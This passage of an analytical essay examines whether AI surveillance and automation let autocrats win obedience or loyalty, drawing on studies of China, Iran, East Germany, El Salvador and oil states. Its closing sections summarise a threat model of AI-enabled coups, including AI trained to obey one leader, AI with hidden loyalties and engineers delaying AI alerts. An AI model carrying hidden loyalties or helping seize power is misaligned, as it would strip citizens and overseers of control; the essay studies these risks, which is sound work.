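Recorded dissent in China has continued to rise since then. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests and other public dissent. They point out that people still protest about unpaid wages, seized land, pollution and corrupt local officials, even though China is one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

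A rising count of protests doesn't contradict the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared places with more of the technology to places with less, and found fewer protests than there would otherwise have been. The count can still rise if more factories leave wages unpaid, and it may also rise because the monitors get better at finding incidents.

Some protesters appeal to the central government against a local boss or mayor, so a protest over wages does not mean that someone is disloyal to Xi Jinping. The rise in protests shows that surveillance has not made people obedient on everything, but we can learn little from it about how many of them support the leadership.

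### Headscarves and an uprising in Iran

After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras with AI to identify women who broke the law on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking it. The state still had to punish each woman the cameras identified, which becomes harder as more women break the law.

In January 2026, millions of Iranians in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The uprising shows that years of monitoring had not made the population loyal, or even obedient, and that the government could stay in power anyway. It doesn't show how well a system built to forecast revolts would have done, because the cameras were meant to enforce a dress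 code.

Fear of surveillance can make people obey even when the technology doesn't work. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell and no prisoner could tell whether the guard was looking. A government that exaggerates what its AI can see may get the same effect cheaply. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and think it stops working once people have seen the system fail. They may be right about systems that fail often, but as the technology improves, a ruler will have less need to bluff.

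### Where surveillance has worked

Famous cases of dissidents and protesters defeating surveillance make it look weaker than it is, because people who think about joining a protest and decide to stay at home leave no trace. The study of facial recognition is valuable partly because it compares places in similar weather, and so can detect protests that never happened. Carrozza and colleagues, who are sceptical of AI as an instrument of control, also accept that surveillance may be suppressing some unseen dissent.

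Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the clearest case of intensive control. The government has combined biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The calibration dilemma is much weaker in such places. It depends on false alarms causing public anger that hurts the government, but a government that already treats a whole people as suspects may not see flagging innocent members as an error. If the majority elsewhere in the country doesn't object, the government faces little political backlash.

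Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the policing system used in Xinjiang. They list features that made repression easier, including central collections of official records, data that mark people as members of a protected group, and staff who don't follow the rules for human oversight. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. None of these features requires the system to predict accurately who will rebel.

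Open protest in Xinjiang would be extremely dangerous, so its absence is no sign of loyalty. The region shows that a state can obtain far-reaching obedience without the population's affection. It is unclear from this case how much of that obedience depends on AI, because the Chinese authorities also rely on a dense network of police stations, neighbourhood committees and local officials.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI could make more difference in countries that are only now becoming autocratic. China spent decades building its network of officials before it added cameras. A newer autocracy can buy facial recognition and a "safe city" control room as a package, gaining abilities it could not have developed alone. Chinese demand for surveillance has probably made such packages easier to find. Beraja and colleagues found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after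 they won a police contract in a place with recent unrest.

A government that buys a surveillance system still needs people who will act on its alerts, and may not have them. But even a partial system could help the government find the few hundred organisers an opposition movement depends on.

### From obedience to belief

Everything so far concerns people who obey while their opinion of the regime stays the same or gets worse. Many regimes have hoped that obedience would eventually turn into belief, and it might do so in two ways.

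One way obedience could become loyalty is through habit. Someone who praises the leader every morning may grow uncomfortable thinking of herself as a liar, and may come to think she means it. Something like this happened to the Californian householders who put up tiny road-safety signs, but nobody had forced them to, so the easiest explanation for their choice was that they cared about safety. Someone who obeys in front of a camera can more easily attribute her obedience to the camera, so obvious surveillance should be a poor way to turn habit into belief.

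The closest evidence on habit also suggests that surveillance produces obedience rather than loyalty. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If obedience had turned into conviction, it should have lasted after the fear wore off. But following everyday rules is very different from loving a leader, and the study doesn't cover a lifetime of monitoring.

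Surveillance that people hardly notice might make it easier for them to believe that they support the government by choice. Guo and Kostka write in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely conceal the repressive side of digital control and use propaganda to make the rest seem normal. But monitoring that people don't notice gives them no reason to change their behaviour, so it creates no new habits that could lead to belief. It can help a ruler find opponents without making anyone more loyal.

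Reactions also depend on what people think surveillance is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to study how people respond to increasingly intrusive surveillance when they learn that the state intends to use it for control. They attribute the responses to people weighing the benefits of surveillance against its risks. Someone who accepts cameras because they deter burglars may stop accepting them after a cousin is arrested.

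The other way, which seems more plausible, is through children. Nazi schools left many pupils with lifelong prejudices, and had the greatest effect where families already agreed with the teachers. A parent who disagrees with the textbook can say so at home, but may stay silent if they believe a phone, a speaker or the child's AI tutor might report the conversation. The child will then hear only one side. In this way, surveillance would help produce belief by silencing the people who would have contradicted the lesson.

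There is no good evidence on whether growing up under surveillance makes people loyal. Nearly every East German under 40 in 1989 had grown up with the Stasi, and few of them fought to save the government when it fell. But many had also watched West German television, which a ruler with tighter control of information could have prevented. The Nazi results come from schools and youth organisations, so they can't show what monitoring at home would have added. The Stasi study found lasting distrust among people who had lived under surveillance, but it didn't test whether those who had been children at the time felt more warmly about the old regime than others did.

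China's pilot counties could provide a better test. A child who was six when the first street cameras were introduced there in 2008 is now about 24. Researchers could compare such people with others of the same age from similar counties that got cameras later, using a list experiment with placebo names to estimate how many in each group support the leadership. Other counties soon installed cameras too, so the groups' exposure might differ by only a few years of childhood. Street cameras also can't pick up what parents say at dinner. An AI tutor can, but the first children to grow up with one are still at school.

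## Whether people would trade liberty for comfort

People can also give up freedom without being watched or frightened, because a ruler offers something they want more. In what political scientists call an authoritarian bargain, citizens accept fewer political rights in return for income, services or security. Tocqueville's flock and Huxley's contented citizens are extreme versions.

People can trade liberty for comfort without being loyal. Someone who supports the president only while electricity is cheap is complying in return for a reward. To judge such a trade, we need to know whether people made it willingly and whether they could get their freedom back.

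### Evidence from oil states

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing parallel to governments that might one day be funded by AI. A government that taxes wages depends on people having wages, and taxpayers tend to ask what they get for their money. Oil revenue lets a government hand out jobs and cheap fuel while asking very little of its people.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for a say in government, that oil money pays for police and soldiers, and that oil wealth doesn't bring the education and varied jobs that help people organise elsewhere. Only the first of these explanations involves people trading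 liberty for comfort, so an oil-rich ruler's survival doesn't prove that his people accepted such a trade.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with each other confuses the effects of oil with the effects of history. Kuwait's ruling family, for example, was in power long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, some back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some of their results, higher resource income went with slightly more democracy.

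Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil made a change to democracy less likely after about 1980, but not before. Other things also changed around 1980, so this doesn't settle the dispute. But if Andersen and Ross are right, oil's political effect depends on who collects the money. A government whose citizens rent their AI from a foreign company might gain no more independence from taxpayers than oil-producing governments had in 1950.

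### If the income came from AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the oil argument to AI that can replace workers. Governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce things and pay taxes. If AI did the producing, a government or company that owned it would get much less back from spending on people.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers. If half the workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose 40. Now suppose AI replaces the workers and the government earns 300 a year from the AI. It could pay far more generous benefits than before, but a strike would cost it nothing. AI would therefore make the authoritarian bargain easier to afford and give the ruler less reason to keep it.

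*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as ordinary incentives lead institutions to rely on AI instead of people. This could happen without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. In this scenario, people might accept each small change for its convenience and never face an overall choice between liberty and comfort.

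Both arguments are forecasts, and critics dispute their assumptions. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent a resource curse. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it was dangerous. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios in general assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who were losing their jobs and influence might use what influence they had left to interrupt that progress.

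In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but serious possibility, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Television and contentment in East Germany

Comfort can increase support for a dictatorship. The best evidence comes from East Germany, where the comfort was West German television and access to it depended on geography. The signal reached most of the country, but hills and distance kept it out of most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans from the winter of 1988–89. In Dresden, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

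Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of their government, although many scholars had assumed that the broadcasts undermined it by showing people a richer and freer country. Watching raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, an increase of 11–15%. It also raised people's satisfaction with how they could spend their free time by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The researchers concluded that people had watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

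People's behaviour supports the survey. East Germans who applied to emigrate risked losing their jobs, yet in 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of about 6 in the other seven districts in the study. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception had about twice as many applications per resident as counties with some reception. When residents of one small town put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials asked the authorities to let it stay, reporting that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials had a reason to exaggerate, but the government found such reports convincing enough to legalise most private dishes in August 1988.

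The survey covered mostly teenagers and young adults, with an average age of 23, so older people may have reacted differently. It also shows that contentment can do little to protect a government. That winter, 78% of respondents said they largely or fully felt attached to East Germany, and 65% largely or fully felt that political power was exercised in line with their views. The Berlin Wall fell within a year. Some respondents probably hid their opinions, even though they answered anonymously and put their questionnaires in a sealed urn.

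These results also make it less likely that foreign television explains why so few young East Germans defended their government. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern later studied the 1989 protests and concluded that West German television had not helped spur them.

AI could supply far more entertainment than two West German channels did, and a ruler would not need to import it. But the East German result compares people who had television worth watching with people who had almost nothing else to do in the evening. Someone who already has a phone full of videos would probably gain much less from better ones.

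### Students who could have read the news

Contented people may not know what they are missing, and may not look for it. Between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang tested this by giving university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). An earlier draft of the paper describes an 18-month experiment with 1,800 students.

Nearly half of the students who received only the tools to bypass censorship never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign websites and quizzes that paid small prizes. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, these students increased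 their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* from almost none to 5.6 minutes a week, and kept reading after the prizes stopped.

Trust in China's government was also 21% lower among the newly exposed students, and they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. About 23% of them paid to keep their access after the experiment. But they were no more likely to plan to protest, and little of what they learned spread. When one student knew about a censored event, a roommate who didn't read foreign news was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it.

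The students at first ignored a free tool for reading uncensored news. A few months of encouragement got them interested, apparently because they had underestimated how useful the news would be. Their initial lack of interest could easily have been mistaken for consent to censorship. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains it, since the encouragement did nothing to make reading foreign news safer.

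Foreign media lowered support for the government among the encouraged students but raised it among East Germans, probably because the students read news while East Germans watched mostly entertainment. An AI assistant could lower support by mentioning a foreign report people hadn't asked about, or raise it by always suggesting something more amusing.

### What people gave up during the pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could ask people about giving up rights while governments were restricting those rights. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Early in the pandemic, more than 80% of respondents in China said they would sacrifice their own rights during such a crisis to protect society's health, compared with about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan.

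Fear made people more willing to give up rights. The researchers compared the same regions in weeks with more and fewer deaths, and estimated that a one standard deviation rise in worry about health increased this willingness by 10.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, some respondents saw information about overwhelmed hospitals and how the virus spread. The researchers estimated that the added worry increased willingness to give up rights by 16 percentage points, and willingness to download a contact-tracing app by 22 percentage points.

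Poorer respondents were more protective of their rights, which is evidence against the idea that the poor would give up their freedom first. Those in the poorest quarter were 14 percentage points less willing to give up their rights than those in the richest quarter. Black Americans were 8 percentage points less willing than white Americans, and South Koreans who had fled the North, or had close relatives who had, were also less willing.

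The questions were about "a crisis like the current one", so people were agreeing to give up their rights temporarily. A ruler who wanted to keep the powers would have to prolong the crisis, or at least convince people that it was continuing.

### Approval of social credit

China's social credit schemes reward or punish people and businesses based on whether the authorities or a company consider their behaviour trustworthy. The schemes vary widely from place to place, and there is no single national score. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in early 2018. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80% approved of social credit and 1% disapproved.

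Most respondents knew the system from a commercial app. More than 80% used a company's scheme, which might let them rent things without a deposit, and only 7% knew that they were in a local government's scheme. Richer, better-educated people in cities approved most, and they also had access to the most benefits. Many respondents were therefore approving of something more like a loyalty card than a system of political control.

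In *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) asked 215 students in mainland China about a single score that would determine privileges such as booking high-speed trains. Approval fell from 53% to 29% after the students read about possible benefits and dangers. The same information made German students slightly more favourable and did not change Taiwanese students' views, so it was not simply hostile to the idea. But the study had no control group of Chinese students who answered twice without reading anything.

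A randomised experiment found a smaller drop, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao surveyed 750 students at three leading universities. Reading that the system could punish someone for criticising the government lowered average support by 12%, from 7.5 out of 10 to about 6.6. Most students who read this apparently still supported the system. Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media. The researchers found that only one of 646 state media reports on social credit mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

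Guo and Kostka tested reactions to surveillance and censorship with 4,507 people in China. Participants read about a character called Xiao Zhang, who in some versions found that the authorities were recording his payments, journeys and chats. Readers of those versions felt less happy and secure, and their support for such control was lower. The drop in support was much smaller when the questions were about the government's real policies instead of Xiao Zhang's situation. Participants may have hidden their opinions of the real policies or found ways to justify what they already lived with.

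### El Salvador's popular emergency

El Salvador is the clearest current case of people supporting a leader who has suspended their rights. In March 2022, gangs killed more than 80 people in three days, and President Nayib Bukele asked congress for emergency powers. By mid-2026, congress had extended the emergency 52 times, a month at a time, according to EFE's *Salvadoreños califican a presidente Bukele con nota de 8,24, según encuesta* (2026).

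The gains in safety are large. The official murder rate fell from above 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 18 in 2021 and 1.9 in 2024. The recent figures exclude some deaths, such as those of suspected gang members killed by police, and much of the fall came before the emergency. Still, people who used to pay gangs for permission to run a shop, or who couldn't safely cross into the next neighbourhood, have gained a freedom they use every day. But by mid-2025 the police had detained more than 85,000 people, about one resident in 70, many without solid evidence, and Bukele has acknowledged that thousands of them were innocent.

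Canal 12's *Costo de la vida continúa preocupando a los salvadoreños* reports that in a face-to-face CID Gallup poll in September 2026, 92% approved of Bukele and 87% wanted the emergency to continue. An online poll a few days later put his approval at 90%, according to Infobae's *Nueve de cada diez salvadoreños respaldan la gestión presidencial de Nayib Bukele* (2026). The similar results suggest that not many people were afraid to criticise him to an interviewer's face, though respondents may have felt no safer answering on a phone, and the online poll covered only people with internet access.

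Support for Bukele is weaker when polls ask for more than approval. Infobae's *El 88.1% de los salvadoreños respalda a Nayib Bukele* (2026) reports that the latest poll by LPG Datos, the research unit of a Salvadoran newspaper, found 88.1% approval, but only 34.2% approved "a lot" and 53.9% "somewhat". Diario Ahora's *El 60 % de los salvadoreños cree que Bukele es el mejor* (2026) reports that 60% think he is the best presidential candidate. The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026) reports that 55.1% backed his party and 41.2% named no party. Some of those who named no party may be indifferent, and others may have kept their choice private.

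Salvadorans have reasons to keep quiet. In 2025, police arrested Ruth López, a prominent anti-corruption lawyer, and her organisation, Cristosal, moved its work abroad. That year, a majority of Salvadorans told the university institute Iudop that someone who criticised the president or the government could suffer for it. A person may be sincerely grateful that the gangs have gone and also afraid to criticise the government, and a poll can't show whether they would still approve of it if they could hear their neighbours' complaints.

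AI did not create this support, but it may affect how the next generation sees Bukele. In December 2025, the government and xAI announced that Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Grok has shown a bias towards its owner, though there is no evidence that the Salvadoran version favours Bukele. Outsiders would find it harder to check classroom conversations than Grok's public replies on X.

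### Would people choose to be ruled by AI?

Dissatisfaction with politicians makes some people receptive to giving AI political power. For *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University asked people in 11 countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an algorithm. Support was 51% across Europe, 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% in Britain were opposed. In international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project in 2025, people trusted their chatbots more than their elected representatives.

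Respondents compared politicians they knew with an algorithm they had to imagine, and they could imagine one that took no bribes and had no owner. The survey didn't measure what people would think of the algorithm after it had raised their taxes or closed their local hospital. Trust in politicians is also low in many countries, so people who trust a chatbot more than a politician may still not trust the chatbot much.

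People are warier when the question is about AI itself. In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while one in ten were more excited than concerned. This is consistent with the European survey, since someone can worry about AI and still think it would do better than parliament. But a politician who proposed rule by AI would have to win over many people who already worry about it.

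In November 2026, the idea caused a public dispute among companies building the most advanced AI systems. Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should hand authority to superintelligent AI safely instead of fighting to keep control. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and Anthropic's response that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it. The anonymous accounts can't show how many employees hold the view.

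Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few days earlier, without naming Anthropic, that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who also did not name Anthropic, had called losing all "agency and control and voice" in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports.

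Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In an extract in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same applies to government by AI. He distinguishes this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he wants governments, companies, individuals and society to decide together how much autonomy AI should have.

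All three men publicly oppose handing government to AI, but they still disagree about where a job ends and government begins. An AI system that checks one application for disability benefit is doing a job. If it checks every application, and no official understands its decisions well enough to overturn them, it governs the people who depend on that benefit, even though nobody voted for the change. A public promise to keep humans in charge doesn't determine how many decisions those humans will still understand. Amodei accuses rivals of praising human control while selling much the same automation as everyone else, and he seems to be right about this.

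### What would make the choice voluntary

Informed consent requires knowing the risks. By that standard, much of the support for social credit was not fully informed, because approval fell once people read about political punishment. But information doesn't always end support, since the students in the randomised experiment still rated social credit at about 6.6 out of 10. We can't dismiss their view just because we would have chosen differently.

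A choice also means less if nobody can reverse it. Voters can replace a bad mayor in a few years, but if they help to abolish elections, they decide for everyone who later changes their mind. Salvadorans are due to vote on 28 February 2027, so they can still remove Bukele in principle. But according to El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026), his allies in congress have changed the constitution to allow indefinite re-election with six-year terms, and he accepted the nomination for a third term in November, telling supporters that "we need six more years". An opponent would have to campaign under emergency rule against a president whose party controls congress.

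Children live with the trade without having agreed to it. A Salvadoran born in 2022 will benefit from safer streets but won't remember the gangs, so the state of emergency may seem normal to her. In the pandemic surveys, Germans born in the former East became less willing than West Germans to give up rights as the months passed. People who have lived without certain freedoms may be the best judges of what those freedoms are worth. If the trade lasts long enough, nobody alive will be able to compare life before and after it.

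People who defend trading liberty for comfort have a serious case. A single vote almost never decides an election, while being able to walk home safely matters every evening. Someone who prefers the safety is not confused, and it would be condescending for foreigners in safe countries to say she is. People also delegate important decisions to surgeons, pilots and central banks, and a sensible person might delegate to an AI system too if it governed better than quarrelling politicians.

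The biggest weakness of this defence is that the people who gain are often not the people who are harmed. A majority's agreement to give up its own right to a fair trial doesn't count as consent from an innocent man who is already in prison. Permanent delegation also differs from the ordinary kind, in which a patient can leave a surgeon and a parliament can change the law that governs its central bank. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Even if people may sign away their own lives, they can't give up the freedom of the next generation.

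A contented population could therefore reasonably accept strong or even automated government, provided people could still find out what the government was doing and dismiss it, and their children could do the same. Those conditions would make the arrangement much less attractive to a ruler.

### When the benefits stop

Bukele's ratings in 2026 offer a small test of whether people would trade liberty for comfort, because they changed within the year. Salvadorans' satisfaction with him fell in the spring and then partly recovered, according to Infobae's report on the LPG Datos polls.

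| Share of Salvadorans who say | January 2026 | May 2026 | Latest poll, published 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve of Bukele | 91.9% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| He helps to solve security problems | 92.5% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| He is keeping his promises | 64.2% | 46.6% | 57.8% |

Between January and May, the share of Salvadorans who thought Bukele was keeping his promises fell by almost 18 percentage points, but his approval fell by only 6 points, about as much as his rating on security. This fits the idea that Salvadorans will forgive a great deal while the streets stay safe. Three polls aren't enough to establish this, and fear might also have kept approval high. In the university poll in May, 70.7% called the economy the country's main problem. The idea would face a harder test if the gangs returned, or if people came to take safety for granted and cared more about prices.

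Elsewhere, people have stopped supporting governments that could no longer provide benefits, without necessarily gaining freedom. Algeria's government paid for subsidies and jobs with oil and gas money until prices collapsed in 1986. In October 1988, young people rioted in the capital and other cities, and the army killed hundreds of them. The government legalised rival parties the next year. In 1992, the army cancelled an election that Islamists were winning, and a civil war followed.

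Under Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's oil paid for food, housing and clinics. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and millions of people left the country. Maduro lost most of his support but stayed in power throughout the collapse because the army and the police kept backing him.

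## Whether a ruler with AI still needs the public's loyalty

Nicolás Maduro lost the support of most Venezuelans but kept the army's, and he stayed in power. If a ruler can stay in power without public support, mass loyalty may not be the outcome to fear most. Whether it is depends on whose cooperation the ruler needs and whether AI could replace those people.

### Whose support rulers have needed

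A ruler can't disperse a crowd, collect taxes or run a power station alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions and report back honestly, and workers have to produce something to tax. Where elections are real, voters have to turn out too. Any of these groups can refuse. As La Boétie saw, rulers buy much of this cooperation, so it is often compliance rather than loyalty.

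Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, told the Human Rights Foundation that from 1945 to the late 1980s autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside the regime. The public has mattered more since then. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes a count by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. Protests brought down ten of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of them after mass protests. The public played a direct part in about two thirds of the cases.

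The count leaves out regimes that survived, so it can't show how likely an unpopular ruler is to fall. According to Democracy Digest, the same researchers found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. They link the increase to digital tools, but the end of the Cold War may also explain part of it, because foreign powers backed many coups during that period.

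### Loyal subordinates and competent ones

Rulers also have to worry about their most capable subordinates. Suppose one general has an 80% chance of winning a border war and a 10% chance of leading a coup, while another has a 50% chance of winning and a 1% chance of leading a coup. Although the country would be better off with the first general, a ruler who could survive a lost border war but not a coup may well choose the second.

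Rulers who choose officials for their loyalty tend to get less competent ones, a problem political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off. Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that totalitarian regimes fill their posts with "crackpots and fools", whose mediocrity is the best guarantee of their loyalty. A state run by such people makes bad decisions and handles crises poorly.

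Xi Jinping may be putting loyalty ahead of competence in China's army. The Ta Nea opinion article *Το υψηλό κόστος της πολιτικής παράνοιας* (2026) says that he has dismissed about 29 of the country's 42 top military leaders since 2023, and that the army now has almost no senior officers with combat experience. It attributes the dismissals to his fear of rivals. The official reasons are corruption and breaches of discipline, and some of the officers may well have been corrupt, so the dismissals alone don't prove that he put loyalty first.

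An AI system that was both capable and obedient would free a ruler from this choice.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that a ruler with AI could do without the public's loyalty. It notes that even dictators rely on many other people, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI, including robots, could do those people's work, and its developers could build it to obey one person. A ruler would then no longer depend on anyone's consent.

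Soldiers matter most in this argument because someone who attempts a coup today has to persuade some of them to take part and others not to intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. But past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a leader would not need to automate the whole army. Automating a small part could be enough if that part obeyed him and could keep the rest from intervening.

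After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work, much as in the intelligence curse. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him. With enough obedient machines, he could govern even if the population despised him.

They don't expect AI systems to obey one leader by default. Many people would press for systems that follow the law, especially in armies and governments. But in one of their scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties that are very hard to detect.

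The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its three authors said in April 2025 that both were far beyond what existed. Some military work already needs far fewer people than it once did. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that with the Pentagon's Maven system, a handful of operators can do targeting work that took thousands of people two decades ago. But Maven is not fully autonomous, and targeting alone does not let a government occupy a city or guard a prison.

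### The engineers who remain

In *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) accept that AI could help autocrats escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them. But they argue that the ruler would then depend on a much smaller group of people who are harder to supervise.

Russian television illustrates the appeal of replacing people with AI, since a generated presenter can't protest. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a state channel, walked onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, has since said that some of RT's presenters are AI-generated, and that nobody will arrest them or search their homes.

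Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* describes one example of monitoring, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built to find corrupt officials. Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a government contract bid in a relative's name. If it calculated a high enough chance of corruption, it alerted the authorities. It caught 8,721 officials from 2012 onwards, though most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

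The developers tried Zero Trust in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote, to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even so, several local governments had switched it off by 2019. An official whose agency still used it spoke of "enormous pressure". The researchers saw little hope of extending it nationwide.

Gunitsky suggests that Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. The numbers support this only weakly. Over roughly the same period, China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees. Zero Trust's cases were about 0.6% of that total and came from about 1% of the country's administrative areas. These areas may have had fewer officials than average, and some of the cases might have gone undetected without the system. But the figures don't show that it caught far more people than ordinary investigators did elsewhere.

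The retreat was also temporary. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that eight central agencies have since issued guidelines for using AI to detect rigged bids and supervise the committees that review bids. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained an administrator in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Local officials will probably find a national policy that Xi supports harder to resist than the earlier experiment in remote counties.

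The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of monarchies, has the most ambitious plan to automate a government. In April its cabinet promised to deliver half of government services through AI agents within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". By August the official line was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

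Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the UAE can meet this target if it includes services in which AI only assists. He thinks a lack of trust and unclear accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The UAE also intends to train every federal employee to use AI, which doesn't suggest that it plans to do without them. The plan is evidence that a monarchy wants AI throughout its administration, but not that it has stopped needing loyal officials, let alone loyal soldiers.

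Any government that relies on AI needs engineers to maintain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually sold the throne. The ruler can't judge their work, and they can influence which threats he hears about. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software, and engineers who had made a deal with a rival could delay its alerts by a few hours.

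When many technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the government deferred their military service and subsidised their mortgages, which suggests that it knows how much it needs them. These measures helped the whole economy, not only the security services, so they are weak evidence that the government feared betrayal. But they show that even a very repressive government sometimes has to win skilled people over instead of threatening them.

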